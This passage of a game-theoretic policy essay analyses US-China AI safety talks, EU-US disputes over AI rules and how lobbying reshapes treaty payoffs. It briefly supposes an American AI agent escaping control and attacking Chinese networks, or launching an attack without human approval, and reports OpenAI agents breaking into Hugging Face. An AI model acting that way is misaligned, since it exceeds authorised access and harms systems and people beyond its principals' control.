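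Both sides show signs of such optimism. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips, while Chinese commentators argued in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). Sharing better information about who is ahead might narrow the disagreement. However, in the older race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams took more risks when they knew each other's capabilities.

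### Warnings and human control

An incident channel seems easier to agree on because both countries could gain from it. Bessent said the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". For example, if an American AI agent got out of control and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning could stop Beijing from mistaking the incident for a deliberate attack.

Setting up the channel is a coordination problem because the governments need a common definition of an incident and someone to answer at each end. They might prefer different definitions, as in the battle of the sexes game. Since most leading laboratories are American, a broad definition would probably require the United States to send more warnings than it received.

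Using the channel could be harder. Suppose a warning is worth 3 to the government that receives it, while the sender loses 1 through embarrassment and exposed weaknesses. The sender might also gain 2 by preventing a misunderstanding, but perhaps only if both governments already habitually send honest warnings.

| One government's payoff | Sender gains nothing | Sender always gains 2 | Sender gains 2 only if both warn |
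|---|---|---|---|
| Both warn | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the other warns | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this one warns | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither warns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each keeps its own incidents secret. In the second, warning is each government's dominant strategy. The third is a stag hunt, in which a government should warn if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

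In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay in China Focus, Charlie Andrade argues that mutual vulnerability makes a notification channel "self-enforcing". This is true in the second case, but not in the first. A government might well prefer to hide a stolen model or a flaw in a weapons system. Repeated contact could encourage honesty, but a government that receives no warnings can't easily tell whether its rival has had no incidents or is hiding them.

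Human control of military decisions has a similar problem. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that in 2024 neither country made its policy on nuclear weapons depend on the other's. Each thought that keeping humans in control was sensible anyway, so no enforcement was necessary. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. In a crisis, a commander might be tempted to skip human approval to save time, especially if the other side seems to have done so. From outside, an attack that a human approved could look much like one an AI system launched alone, so neither government could count on detecting a violation.

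### Chips as bargaining material

The United States has AI chips that China wants, but it is less clear that China would make concessions to get them. The most advanced one that China can buy under licence is the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because China is trying to develop its own chips. If he is right, permission to buy H200s would give China little reason to agree to restraint. China might also be keeping orders low to show that it can manage without American chips, which would strengthen its position in negotiations.

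China seems to care more about renting computing power. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

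A seller can cut off rented computing power if the buyer breaks an agreement, whereas an H200 chip keeps working after delivery. The American rules restrict rentals, the concession that would be easiest to withdraw, while still allowing sales of a chip that buyers can keep. If the aim were to trade for safety, one would expect the rules to favor rentals over sales, so they make more sense as an attempt to stay ahead of China.

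The United States is not offering China access to American models either. The government restricts the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive".

China can bargain with rare earths, minerals that many industries need. Shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). In the same article, Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says that Beijing has learned to keep its promises "step by step" instead of all at once. This approach applies the logic of payment by instalments to trade.

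Neither government has publicly offered any of this in exchange for restraint on AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing used the May summit to buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. On that reading, China gains just by keeping the talks going. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, delay normally hurts both sides, and the more patient one gets the better deal. If China expects to catch up in chips while the United States expects to extend its lead, neither may feel much pressure to settle.

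### How much to ask for

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain an exchange between technical experts, with senior officials present but no bargaining. They suggest a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. Each country would share its methods for testing models and reducing risks, then act for its own reasons. Red lines could come later, once the two sides trusted each other more.

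They would also keep chip controls and access to American models off the agenda. They oppose using the talks to make China restrict open-source models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry.

This approach doesn't require either government to give up anything, so it could work even if both would rather race than accept a mutual limit. But it can't secure restraint that a government would regret. It could still affect later decisions if one country's tests convinced the other that a disaster was more likely than it had thought.

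Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours agreements that would probably put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He also favours tighter chip controls, to be discussed separately. Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for the next phase of the talks.

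Andrade proposes outside audits of training runs above a compute threshold, and tests before release for dangerous abilities such as autonomous cyberattacks. Andrade mainly argues that governments should act soon, because perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries now hold the most advanced chips and models, and governments can still deal with them directly. That will be harder once open models and overseas sales have spread the technology.

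A small number of laboratories would certainly make inspections cheaper, and in Gan's model the cost of monitoring determines how long a pause can last. But cheaper inspections don't give a government that prefers to race a reason to sign. McGuire's plan might appeal more to Washington, but Beijing would need a reason to accept new constraints while chip controls were getting tighter. The modest approach therefore looks more achievable for now. Its drawback is that it takes time, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* an agreement to slow down can come too late for the players to keep it.

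### What the models would have predicted

RAND's single-choice model would have predicted that the two countries would not agree to limit AI capabilities, and they did not. But a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or deadlock could each have led to the same result.

The moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues is more informative because it distinguishes between the leader and the laggard. If both states fear losing control equally, the leader generally has more reason to pause. In 2026, however, the United States resisted limits while China, the laggard, called for joint control. This is consistent with the model if the American government sees a catastrophe as less bad, relative to the value of winning, than the Chinese government does. Alternatively, Xi's statements may be a poor guide to what China would do if the United States agreed to stop.

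Stafford and Trager's model predicts that a leader will not share technology with a rival that it considers too far behind to win. The new restrictions and Bessent's confidence about chips fit that prediction, but they would also fit a government that wanted to keep its technology regardless of the size of its lead.

The incident channel fits a coordination game, which would predict quick agreement in principle and slower work on the details. Fearon's argument that short agreements are easier to reach may also apply. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. Their AI agreements committed them to little beyond further contact.

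None of these matches confirms a model. The payoffs are inferred from the same events the models are supposed to explain, so a good fit is partly guaranteed. The payoffs may also have changed during the autumn. Between Trump's reluctance in September and the announcement of guardrails in November, there were midterm elections, technology outages in the United States and a scandal over alleged Chinese spying involving Nvidia's chief executive. An analyst could explain the shift by changing the American payoffs afterwards, but could explain almost any outcome that way.

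A written offer would better test whether the talks are in deadlock. If the United States refused a verifiable mutual limit that let it keep its lead, the case for deadlock would be stronger. If it accepted a burdensome limit with inspections, either the inferred ranking of its preferences was wrong or those preferences had changed. For the incident channel, the most useful evidence would be a warning about a failure that the sender could have kept secret.

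## European and American rules on AI models

The United States and China did not agree on any limits on AI in their 2026 talks. The United States and the European Union disagree mostly about whose rules should bind companies that sell AI in both markets. Both sides might gain from a single set of rules, but each would prefer to write those rules itself.

### Two governments and two rulebooks

Suppose a common rule is worth 3 to the side that wrote it and 2 to the other. If each side keeps its own rule, each gets d. If each adopts the other's, each gets 0, because companies still face two sets of rules and neither side has the rule it wanted. The EU's payoff comes first in each cell.

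| | US uses the European rule | US uses the American rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU uses the European rule | 3, 2 | d, d |
| EU uses the American rule | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

When the US keeps the American rule, the EU gets 2 by adopting it and d by keeping its own. The US faces the same choice when the EU keeps the European rule. The value of d is higher if the two systems work well side by side, or if governments care a lot about making their own laws.

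If d is below 2, this is a battle of the sexes, with one stable outcome for each common rule, but the sides may end up with neither. If d is 1 and the EU thinks the US will keep the American rule with probability q, the EU expects 3(1 − q) + q from holding out and 2q from giving way, so it should hold out unless q is above 0.75. If each side thinks the other will probably hold out but is less than 75 per cent sure, both hold out and get 1, although either could have got 2 by giving way.

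If d is between 2 and 2.5, each side keeps its own rule whatever the other does, but a side payment could make a common rule better for both. At d = 2.2, the side that gives way loses 0.2 and the other gains 0.8, so any payment between 0.2 and 0.8 leaves both better off. The Nash bargaining solution is a payment of 0.5, which gives each side a payoff of 2.5. The payment has to depend on the side that gave way keeping the common rule, because it could otherwise gain 0.2 by going back to its own. This problem doesn't arise when d is below 2.

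When d is above 2.5, no deal benefits both sides. At d = 2.7, for example, the side that gave way would need at least 0.7, and the other would offer at most 0.3.

A tariff threat can get the EU to accept the American rule even when a payment cannot. If the US could credibly threaten a tariff that lowered the EU's payoff from keeping its own rule by 0.8, then at d = 2.7 the EU would get only 1.9 by holding out, so it would accept the American rule and get 2. The two sides together would then get 5 instead of 5.4. A common rule adopted after a tariff threat is therefore not evidence that harmonisation was worth having.

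### Companies move after governments

A company that follows the stricter of two safety rules will often satisfy the laxer one as well, so companies can bring about a common standard even if the governments never agree on one. The table leaves out this possibility because it treats the rules as mutually exclusive.

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a game in which companies respond to what governments do. A government first decides whether to regulate conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a country with laxer rules while still serving customers in the first. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law abroad.

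Companies can easily evade regulation of digital products. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence to copyright claims, and made Google Books accessible in Europe. But governments can respond, as the United States did after an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe to the FBI. Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers American companies' data wherever they store it.

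The EU's AI Act can apply to a provider anywhere in the world if its system affects the EU market. Lancieri and colleagues still see a possible gap in its reach. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models (those usable for many tasks) to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. This uncertainty gives developers a reason to train elsewhere.

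When several governments regulate at once, the game can end in four ways, depending mainly on how far the governments' aims differ and how much companies lose by making separate products.

| Outcome | When it is likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local regimes coexist | Adapting products is cheap, and governments put up with some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Separate rules are costly, and governments can bridge their differences | Antitrust policy |
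| One side's rules spread | Separate products are costly, and other governments don't insist on their own rules | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China |

The spread of one side's rules is known as the Brussels effect, because the EU has so often been that side.

For example, a developer that earns 10 in Europe and 20 elsewhere might choose between selling a model that complies with the European rule everywhere and maintaining a second version for other markets. Complying lowers its earnings by a share r wherever it sells the compliant model, and maintaining the second version costs 5.

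| The developer's choice | Earnings |
|---|---|
| One compliant version everywhere | 30 − 30r |
| A compliant version for Europe and another for elsewhere | 25 − 10r |
| Leave Europe | 20 |

The developer sells one compliant version everywhere if r is below 0.25, makes two versions if r is between 0.25 and 0.5, and leaves Europe if r is above 0.5. A stricter European rule can therefore have less influence abroad. If r rises from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, the rule goes from protecting users everywhere to protecting only Europeans. If a second version cost 1 instead of 5, the developer would sell the compliant version everywhere only if r was below 0.05.

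So d can change, and it differs between the two governments. If companies sell the compliant version everywhere, the EU gets most of what it wanted from a common rule, even though the US never adopted one. If they leave, the EU has its rule but not the models, which could be worse for it than accepting the American rule. The EU has to predict what companies will do to decide whether to hold out, and companies have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to leave. Apple and Meta have both held back AI models from Europe, citing its unpredictable regulation. Lancieri and colleagues count this among companies' threats, but the companies could equally have held back because the rules really were too costly or unclear.

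Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold think AI rules are likely to fragment, with occasional bursts of cooperation, perhaps within blocs of friendly countries. Governments consider leadership in AI too important to let others set the rules, so the three expect neither worldwide harmonisation nor a Brussels effect. Broad harmonisation would require something like an international consensus that AI threatens humanity. In a shorter article, they cite President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several safety and transparency measures, as a step towards fragmentation and an invitation for companies to move to the United States.

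### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical or biological incidents. The European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026.

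Most of the large American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

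The remaining companies complied less fully. In late August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received one because they had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. In Lancieri and colleagues' terms, this looks like a mixed outcome, in which some companies comply and others wait to see what the government will do.

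The size of the penalties affects that decision. Under the transparency rules that took effect on the same day, fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A 3 per cent fine would cost the developer in the example 0.9. If r is 0.1, selling a compliant version everywhere costs 3, so paying the fine every year would be cheaper. Being shut out of Europe would cost 10, so a developer that put the chance of this above 30 per cent would comply even without fines.

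Regulators also need to know who is complying. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

### American pressure on European digital rules

The Trump administration has attacked European digital regulation since early 2025, but its main targets have been two other laws. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act governs how platforms handle illegal and harmful content. In February 2025 the administration ordered trade officials to scrutinise both, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. Commerce Secretary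 Howard Lutnick later hinted that the United States would lower its 50 per cent tariffs on steel and aluminium only if the EU relaxed its digital rules.

The disagreement point determines whether this is an offer or a threat. If the tariffs would otherwise stay, lowering them is a side payment. But the EU thinks that linking them to its digital rules violates the July 2025 trade truce. On that view, Washington is asking Europe for further concessions in return for tariff terms that Europe had already secured.

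The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day, Trump announced a trade investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Associated Press, *Trump says US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). In October, the United States repeated that it would not lower the steel tariffs unless the EU softened its enforcement of the act, according to a POLITICO report that Penfrat (2026) quotes.

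Trump has been slower to carry out the new threat. On 28 November, Townhall's opinion column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging the administration to begin "formally initiating" the digital investigation. That month, USTR (2026), the American trade representative's office, issued findings against 14 economies under the same trade law, but they concerned excess manufacturing capacity. Although the administration may be keeping the digital investigation in reserve, the delay gives Brussels some reason to doubt the threat, especially since tariffs would also raise costs for American importers.

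The Commission still gained its powers over AI models on schedule, nine days after Trump's announcement, and used them within the month. The American position has not stopped companies from complying. In September, the US Justice Department asked to join X's court challenge to a €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act. Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports that X had already relabelled its blue checkmarks and agreed to widen researchers' access to data. A table that treats the United States as a single player cannot represent a company that complies with a rule while its government fights it.

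The American objection concerns competition with China as well as money. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, an advocacy article, argues that European rules take engineers away from AI and so help Chinese competitors. It cites the 590,000 engineering hours that Meta devoted to the Digital Markets Act. If the US government sees European rules as helping China, its payoff from the European rule may be much less than 2. But most of the article's evidence concerns competition and privacy law, so it is a weak guide to the AI Act's burden on companies.

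### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The EU has relaxed the AI Act in other respects. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since late July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medical devices or to manage workers. Most of these duties would have applied from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

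The timing of the delay is consistent with a concession to Washington, but the content of the Omnibus is less so. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, in the middle of the trade dispute. However, the Omnibus kept the main obligations for general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American laboratories, and did not change the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

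The European campaign for simpler rules began before Trump's second term. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, European leaders asked for action on competitiveness in October 2024, before the American election, and called for a "simplification revolution" that November. American pressure may have made the case more urgent, and American companies that sell high-risk systems also benefit from Europe's delay of the duties on those systems. But neither side has announced a deal in which Europe postponed these duties in return for something.

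The Omnibus matches industry's demands more closely. In 2024 the Draghi report on European competitiveness, which the Commission's president had requested, criticised the AI Act as too complex. The Commission received 718 responses in one round of consultation on simplifying its digital rules and 513 in another, and reported broad support for simpler application and lower compliance costs. The Omnibus extends concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones. It also replaces a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures to support their understanding, partly because of the burden on smaller companies.

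The expected savings are modest, however. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimates them at €297 million to €433 million, less than half of Google's fine in July. The estimate covers only administrative costs, so companies may have wanted the delay for other reasons, such as avoiding changes to their products.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) officially attributes the postponement of the duties to late technical standards, which would tell developers how to comply, and to delays in setting up national authorities. This explains why the EU postponed the high-risk duties but not those for general-purpose developers, who already had a code of practice to follow. It is also a convenient explanation for lawmakers who might not want to admit to yielding to anyone. The Commission first proposed tying the start of the high-risk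 rules to the availability of standards. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which give companies more certainty but could cause the same problem again if the standards are still missing in 2027.

Late standards therefore seem to best explain the delay, while industry's complaints seem to best explain much of the other relief. Trade pressure has the least evidence behind it. The Omnibus still resulted from a bargain, but one within Europe, where the Commission, Parliament and national governments all had to agree. Parliament adopted it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

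The delay could even make the EU less willing to adopt American rules. Cheaper European rules raise the value of keeping them (d in the table) and lower r, so fewer companies have a reason to leave.

The order in which duties take effect could also matter for safety. In Fast Company Middle East, one of the researchers behind a recent game-theoretic model describes how a developer of general-purpose AI and a company that adapts the developer's AI each decide what to spend on safety. Weak safety rules that apply only to the adapting company can backfire, because the developer changes its own spending in response. Europe's rules will be closer to the reverse until December 2027, with safety duties for the most advanced models but not yet for most high-risk applications.

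### How far European rules have spread

Before the AI Act became law, many people expected other countries to follow it. The precedent was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which changed products and inspired legislation abroad. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively predicted that parts of the AI rules would also spread through both products and legislation. They thought companies would be especially likely to sell compliant versions of some high-risk systems worldwide, because a separate version can require different design choices early in development.

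The EU has postponed those high-risk duties, so nobody can yet tell whether companies would follow them elsewhere. The duties for general-purpose models give a partial test. Once a developer publishes a summary of its training data for Europe, anyone in the world can read it. Safety testing may spread too, since a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities is testing the same model it sells in America. But some of these companies might have run the tests without the Act, and their signatures on the European code don't show what they changed in other markets. When Apple and Meta held models back from Europe, they treated it as a separate market, which is the opposite of a Brussels effect.

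Governments have been slower to copy the Act than the forecast suggested. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study by the think tank CERRE whose backers included Amazon and Microsoft, finds that countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore favour international cooperation and non-binding rules. California and New York have passed AI laws, but these resemble the Biden administration's approach. American federal policy has moved towards winning a race with China, which makes Washington less likely to accept anyone else's standard.

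CERRE recommends that the EU build a common approach with these middle-sized powers instead of trying to become a third AI empire. Such a bloc would fit the limited cooperation that Lancieri and colleagues expect. It would also strengthen Europe's position against the United States, because a company that left the bloc's market would lose access to consumers in the other countries as well as the EU's 450 million.

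In late November, Uuk relayed a Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact, in the hope that Trump's losses in the midterm elections would help. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss it with the new Congress, but expected it to take time. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, argued that AI incidents often cross borders, citing one in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If more American lawmakers come to share that concern, separate rules will be worth less to both sides, and d could fall far enough to make a common rule on incidents worthwhile, even if the dispute over platforms continues.

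## When lobbying changes the payoffs

The models so far assume that each government's payoffs are fixed before negotiations begin. But companies and campaign groups spend money to change those payoffs, and the prospect of an agreement gives them more reason to do so. An agreement that would be stable under fixed payoffs can therefore fail because of lobbying inside one of the two countries.

A lobbyist can persuade a government to care more about national advantage, which lowers the weight it puts on safety (w in the compute-limit example). A lobbyist can also persuade it that the danger is smaller than it thought, which lowers its estimate of c, the shared cost of acceleration in RAND's model. Or a lobbyist can seek changes to the text of the rule without changing the government's aims or beliefs, for example by arguing for a higher compute threshold or a later start date.

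Lobbying does not change how dangerous a given course of development is. If a rushed training programme has a 15 per cent chance of ending in disaster, it still has that chance after lobbyists persuade a minister that the figure is 5 per cent. A weaker rule does increase the danger, but only because developers then behave differently.

### Where fixed tables go wrong

Suppose k is 4 in the compute-limit example and both governments give safety a weight of 0.5. The game is a stag hunt, and a mutual limit gives each government a payoff of 7.5. AI companies in country A then persuade their government to lower its weight to 0.4.

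| A's weight 0.4, B's weight 0.5 | B limits | B does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 7, 7.5 | 1.6, 7 |
| A does not limit | 7.6, 2 | 3, 2.5 |

A now does better without a limit whatever B does. B would still limit if A did, but its best reply to A racing is to race too, so neither limits. B's payoff falls from 7.5 to 2.5, although nobody lobbied its government. A also loses, even by its new priorities, because it gets 3 instead of the 7 it would have got from a mutual limit.

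False beliefs can do the same damage. In the RAND example, a head start is worth 2. If c is 3 and both governments know it, restraint is stable and gives each of them 6. If developers persuade both governments that c is only 1, accelerating becomes the dominant strategy, and each government expects 5 but gets 3. Persuading only one of them would have the same result.

If a government thinks that c is 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, its expected value of c is 1 + 2p. Restraint is stable only if this is at least 2, which requires p to be at least one half. The developers can therefore make restraint unstable without proving that AI is safe, by lowering p below one half.

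Expert opinion does not rule out such doubts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition between AI developers or states at 16.6 per cent if current practices continued. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the estimate covers very different disasters. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

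A proposed treaty can also prompt lobbying that makes it unstable. Suppose AI companies must spend $10 million to lower w, their government's weight on safety, by 0.01. With k = 4, a mutual limit stops being stable when w falls below 0.455, so lowering w from 0.5 to that point costs about $45 million. If the treaty would cost the companies $100 million, they will pay for the lobbying. They would have no reason to do so if no treaty were expected. An analyst who measured w before the talks would therefore find 0.5 and wrongly conclude that the treaty could hold.

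The payoffs and the treaty therefore depend on each other, and an analyst has to work out both together. Economists and political scientists have done this mostly for trade.

### Negotiating abroad and at home

Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other at one table, and at a second table each bargains with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. Robert Strauss, an American trade negotiator in the 1970s, recalled spending as much time on domestic constituents and Congress as on foreign trading partners.

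Putnam calls the agreements a government could get approved at home its win-set. A deal is possible only if the two governments' win-sets overlap. In the technology-for-restraint example, any payment from A to B between 1.7 and 5.6 leaves both governments better off. But if A's legislature will approve at most 3 and powerful groups in B insist on at least 3.5, there is no deal. Lobbying can produce this result without changing either leader's mind.

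A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything less generous. But if both sides are constrained this way, there may be no deal that both could get approved at home. Before the Falklands war, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, and each failed for domestic reasons in one country or the other.

Approval need not be democratic or formal. Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In China, the armed forces or a ministry could likewise obstruct an AI agreement without a vote.

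Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the promise approved at home. The inspections and sanctions discussed earlier deter voluntary defection, but they do little when a president sincerely wants a compute limit and cannot win the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. The other government may also struggle to tell whether the president wanted the treaty to pass.

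### Governments that value contributions

Putnam called the two-level game a metaphor and hoped that algebra would follow. Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, supplied some. In their model, each industry's lobby tells its own government how much it will contribute under each possible trade policy. The government then chooses the policy that maximises

contributions + a × public welfare

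where a is the value it puts on a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. Lobbies in both countries make their offers at the same time, and neither government can see what the other has been promised.

In a trade war, each government sets its tariffs alone. If the lobby's members are a tiny share of voters, the tariff protecting its industry is

z/a + 1/e

Here z is larger when the industry produces more and when imports respond less to price. The variable e measures how strongly foreign supply responds to price. The term z/a is the protection the lobby buys. Even a government that lobbies could not influence would charge 1/e, to push down the price foreigners receive. If z is 1 and e is 5, the tariff is 30 per cent when a is 10 and 40 per cent when a is 5.

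A small contribution can sway a government that values contributions and public welfare in this way. Suppose A has such a government in the compute-limit example, and treat the payoffs at w = 0.5 as public welfare. If B limits, A's public gets 7.5 from limiting and 7 from not limiting, so a contribution worth slightly more than 0.5a persuades A's government to refuse. B expects this and refuses too, which reduces the public's payoff to 2.5 in both countries. The public loses 5 points, although the lobby has to compensate the government for a loss of only 0.5.

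The government also ends up worse off. If a is 2, it gets 15 from a mutual limit and at most about 6 from the race, including the contribution. It would have done better to rule out the contribution before the talks began.

Lobbying at home can benefit the public by changing what the other country does. Grossman and Helpman find that when a government cares less about its voters, it sets a higher tariff on an imported good, and the exporting country's government responds in a way that lowers the good's world price. A government that favors its industries over its voters can therefore serve those voters well, because other governments expect it to act aggressively.

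The compute-limit example behaves like this when k is 7 and the game is chicken. If lobbying lowers A's weight from 0.5 to 0.4, racing becomes dominant for A, and B's best reply is to limit alone. A then gets 8.5 by its original weight, compared with 7.5 from a mutual limit. But if B's companies lobby to the same effect, both countries race and get 2.5. Whether lobbying at home helps or hurts the home public therefore depends on k, which is determined by the technology and not by lobbying.

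In trade talks, by contrast, the two governments choose policies that are efficient for themselves, as if a single mediator were taking contributions from the lobbies of both countries. The 1/e term disappears because pushing down the other side's prices only transfers money between the two sides and wastes some of it. Lobbies still have influence, but an industry in one country now bids against its competitors in the other. If they are equally powerful, prices are the same as under free trade.

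Lazarevski (2018), in *Essays on the Political Economy of International Agreements*, objects that this gives special interests almost no role in explaining why countries sign trade agreements. Trade negotiators say instead that talks bring in exporters, who press their own government to give up protection at home in order to gain access to foreign markets. Using American farm data from before 1995, Lazarevski finds no evidence that the government set its policies to move world prices.

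If the negotiators are right, an AI agreement needs an industry that will lobby for it, as exporters do for trade agreements. Chipmakers are the obvious candidates. A treaty that let Nvidia sell more advanced chips to China in return for a limit on training might gain a powerful supporter in Washington. But the same sales could make the limit harder to enforce, so the treaty chipmakers like most might not be a safe one.

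### Terms that the lobby will not fight

*Trade Agreements in the Shadow of Lobbying* (Buzard, 2016) models tariff negotiations between presidents or prime ministers, after which each country's legislature can break the agreement. An industry lobby pays to influence the legislators. A higher agreed tariff reduces what the industry would gain from breaking the agreement, so the negotiators choose a tariff just high enough that lobbying against it isn't worth the money.

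In a worked example with no uncertainty about the vote, that tariff is 0.106. At 0.105 the lobby would spend 0.0025 and the legislature would break the agreement, but at 0.106 the lobby spends nothing and the agreement survives. Without the threat of lobbying, the negotiators would have chosen zero and the legislators 0.05, so the threat alone gets the lobby more than twice the protection that the legislators would have preferred.

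If legislators' votes are uncertain, the negotiators may instead accept a risk that the agreement breaks down. In another version of the example, they set the tariff at 0.078, the lobby spends a little, and the agreement breaks down about half the time. When it does, the tariff rises to about 0.129, the level of a trade war.

In the compute-limit example, the negotiators could similarly weaken the cap until the companies stopped fighting it. If a weaker cap reduces the gain in safety, the change in national advantage and the cost to companies in the same proportion, the threshold for w stays at 0.455, so breaking the treaty still costs about $45 million.

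| Cap | Loss to companies | Cost of breaking it | Result | Payoff to each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | $100 million | $45 million | Companies break it | 2.5 |
| 45 per cent of full strength | $45 million | $45 million | Just holds | 4.75 |

The weaker treaty gives less than the 7.5 that a full cap would have given, but much more than no treaty.

This may not work for catastrophic risk. Raising a tariff slightly above its ideal level does very little harm, so Buzard's negotiators are always willing to do it. But a slightly weaker cap on AI might lose most of its value if it allows the one training run that causes the disaster. Suppose a cap at half strength delivers only a quarter of the safety. A government would then need a weight of at least 0.625 to keep it, so at 0.5 the treaty fails even without lobbying. A cap at 90 per cent strength would be stable at first, but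 breaking it would cost only about $19 million and save the companies $90 million, so no version of the cap would survive.

If a mild cap removed most of the danger, weakening a strict one to win support would be a good bargain. Negotiators therefore need to know how quickly safety falls as the cap rises before they make that trade. They also can't treat a failed experiment as a lesson for next time, as trade negotiators usually can.

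Two more of Buzard's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that an outside authority enforces the trade agreement, but no such authority exists for AI. The second is that negotiators care more about the public than legislators do. That may have been true of American trade policy since the Second World War, but in American AI policy, Congress has sometimes resisted deregulation more than the executive branch has.

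### When lobbies are on the same side

Modern trade agreements deal largely with regulations, on which lobbies in different countries don't always oppose each other. *Are Trade Agreements Good For You?* (Maggi and Ossa, 2020) distinguishes product standards, which apply to whatever a country's consumers buy, from process standards, which apply to how its factories make things.

A looser product standard helps everyone who sells in that market, including foreigners, while a looser process standard helps domestic producers and hurts their foreign competitors. Suppose loosening either standard is worth 3 to domestic producers, and foreign producers gain 2 from the looser product standard and lose 2 from the looser process standard. When a government decides alone, the lobbying pressure for either change is 3. In international talks, foreign producers lobby too, so the net pressure rises to 5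 for a looser product standard and falls to 1 for a looser process standard.

Maggi and Ossa conclude that agreements on product standards can leave the public worse off than no agreement, and that this is more likely when lobbies are strong. The published version, *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation* (2023), describes the result as excessive deregulation. Agreements on process standards do good when lobbies are very weak or very strong, but can do harm when lobbies are moderately strong. Lazarevski similarly finds that lobbying over patent and copyright treaties leads to too much protection and can make a treaty worse than none.

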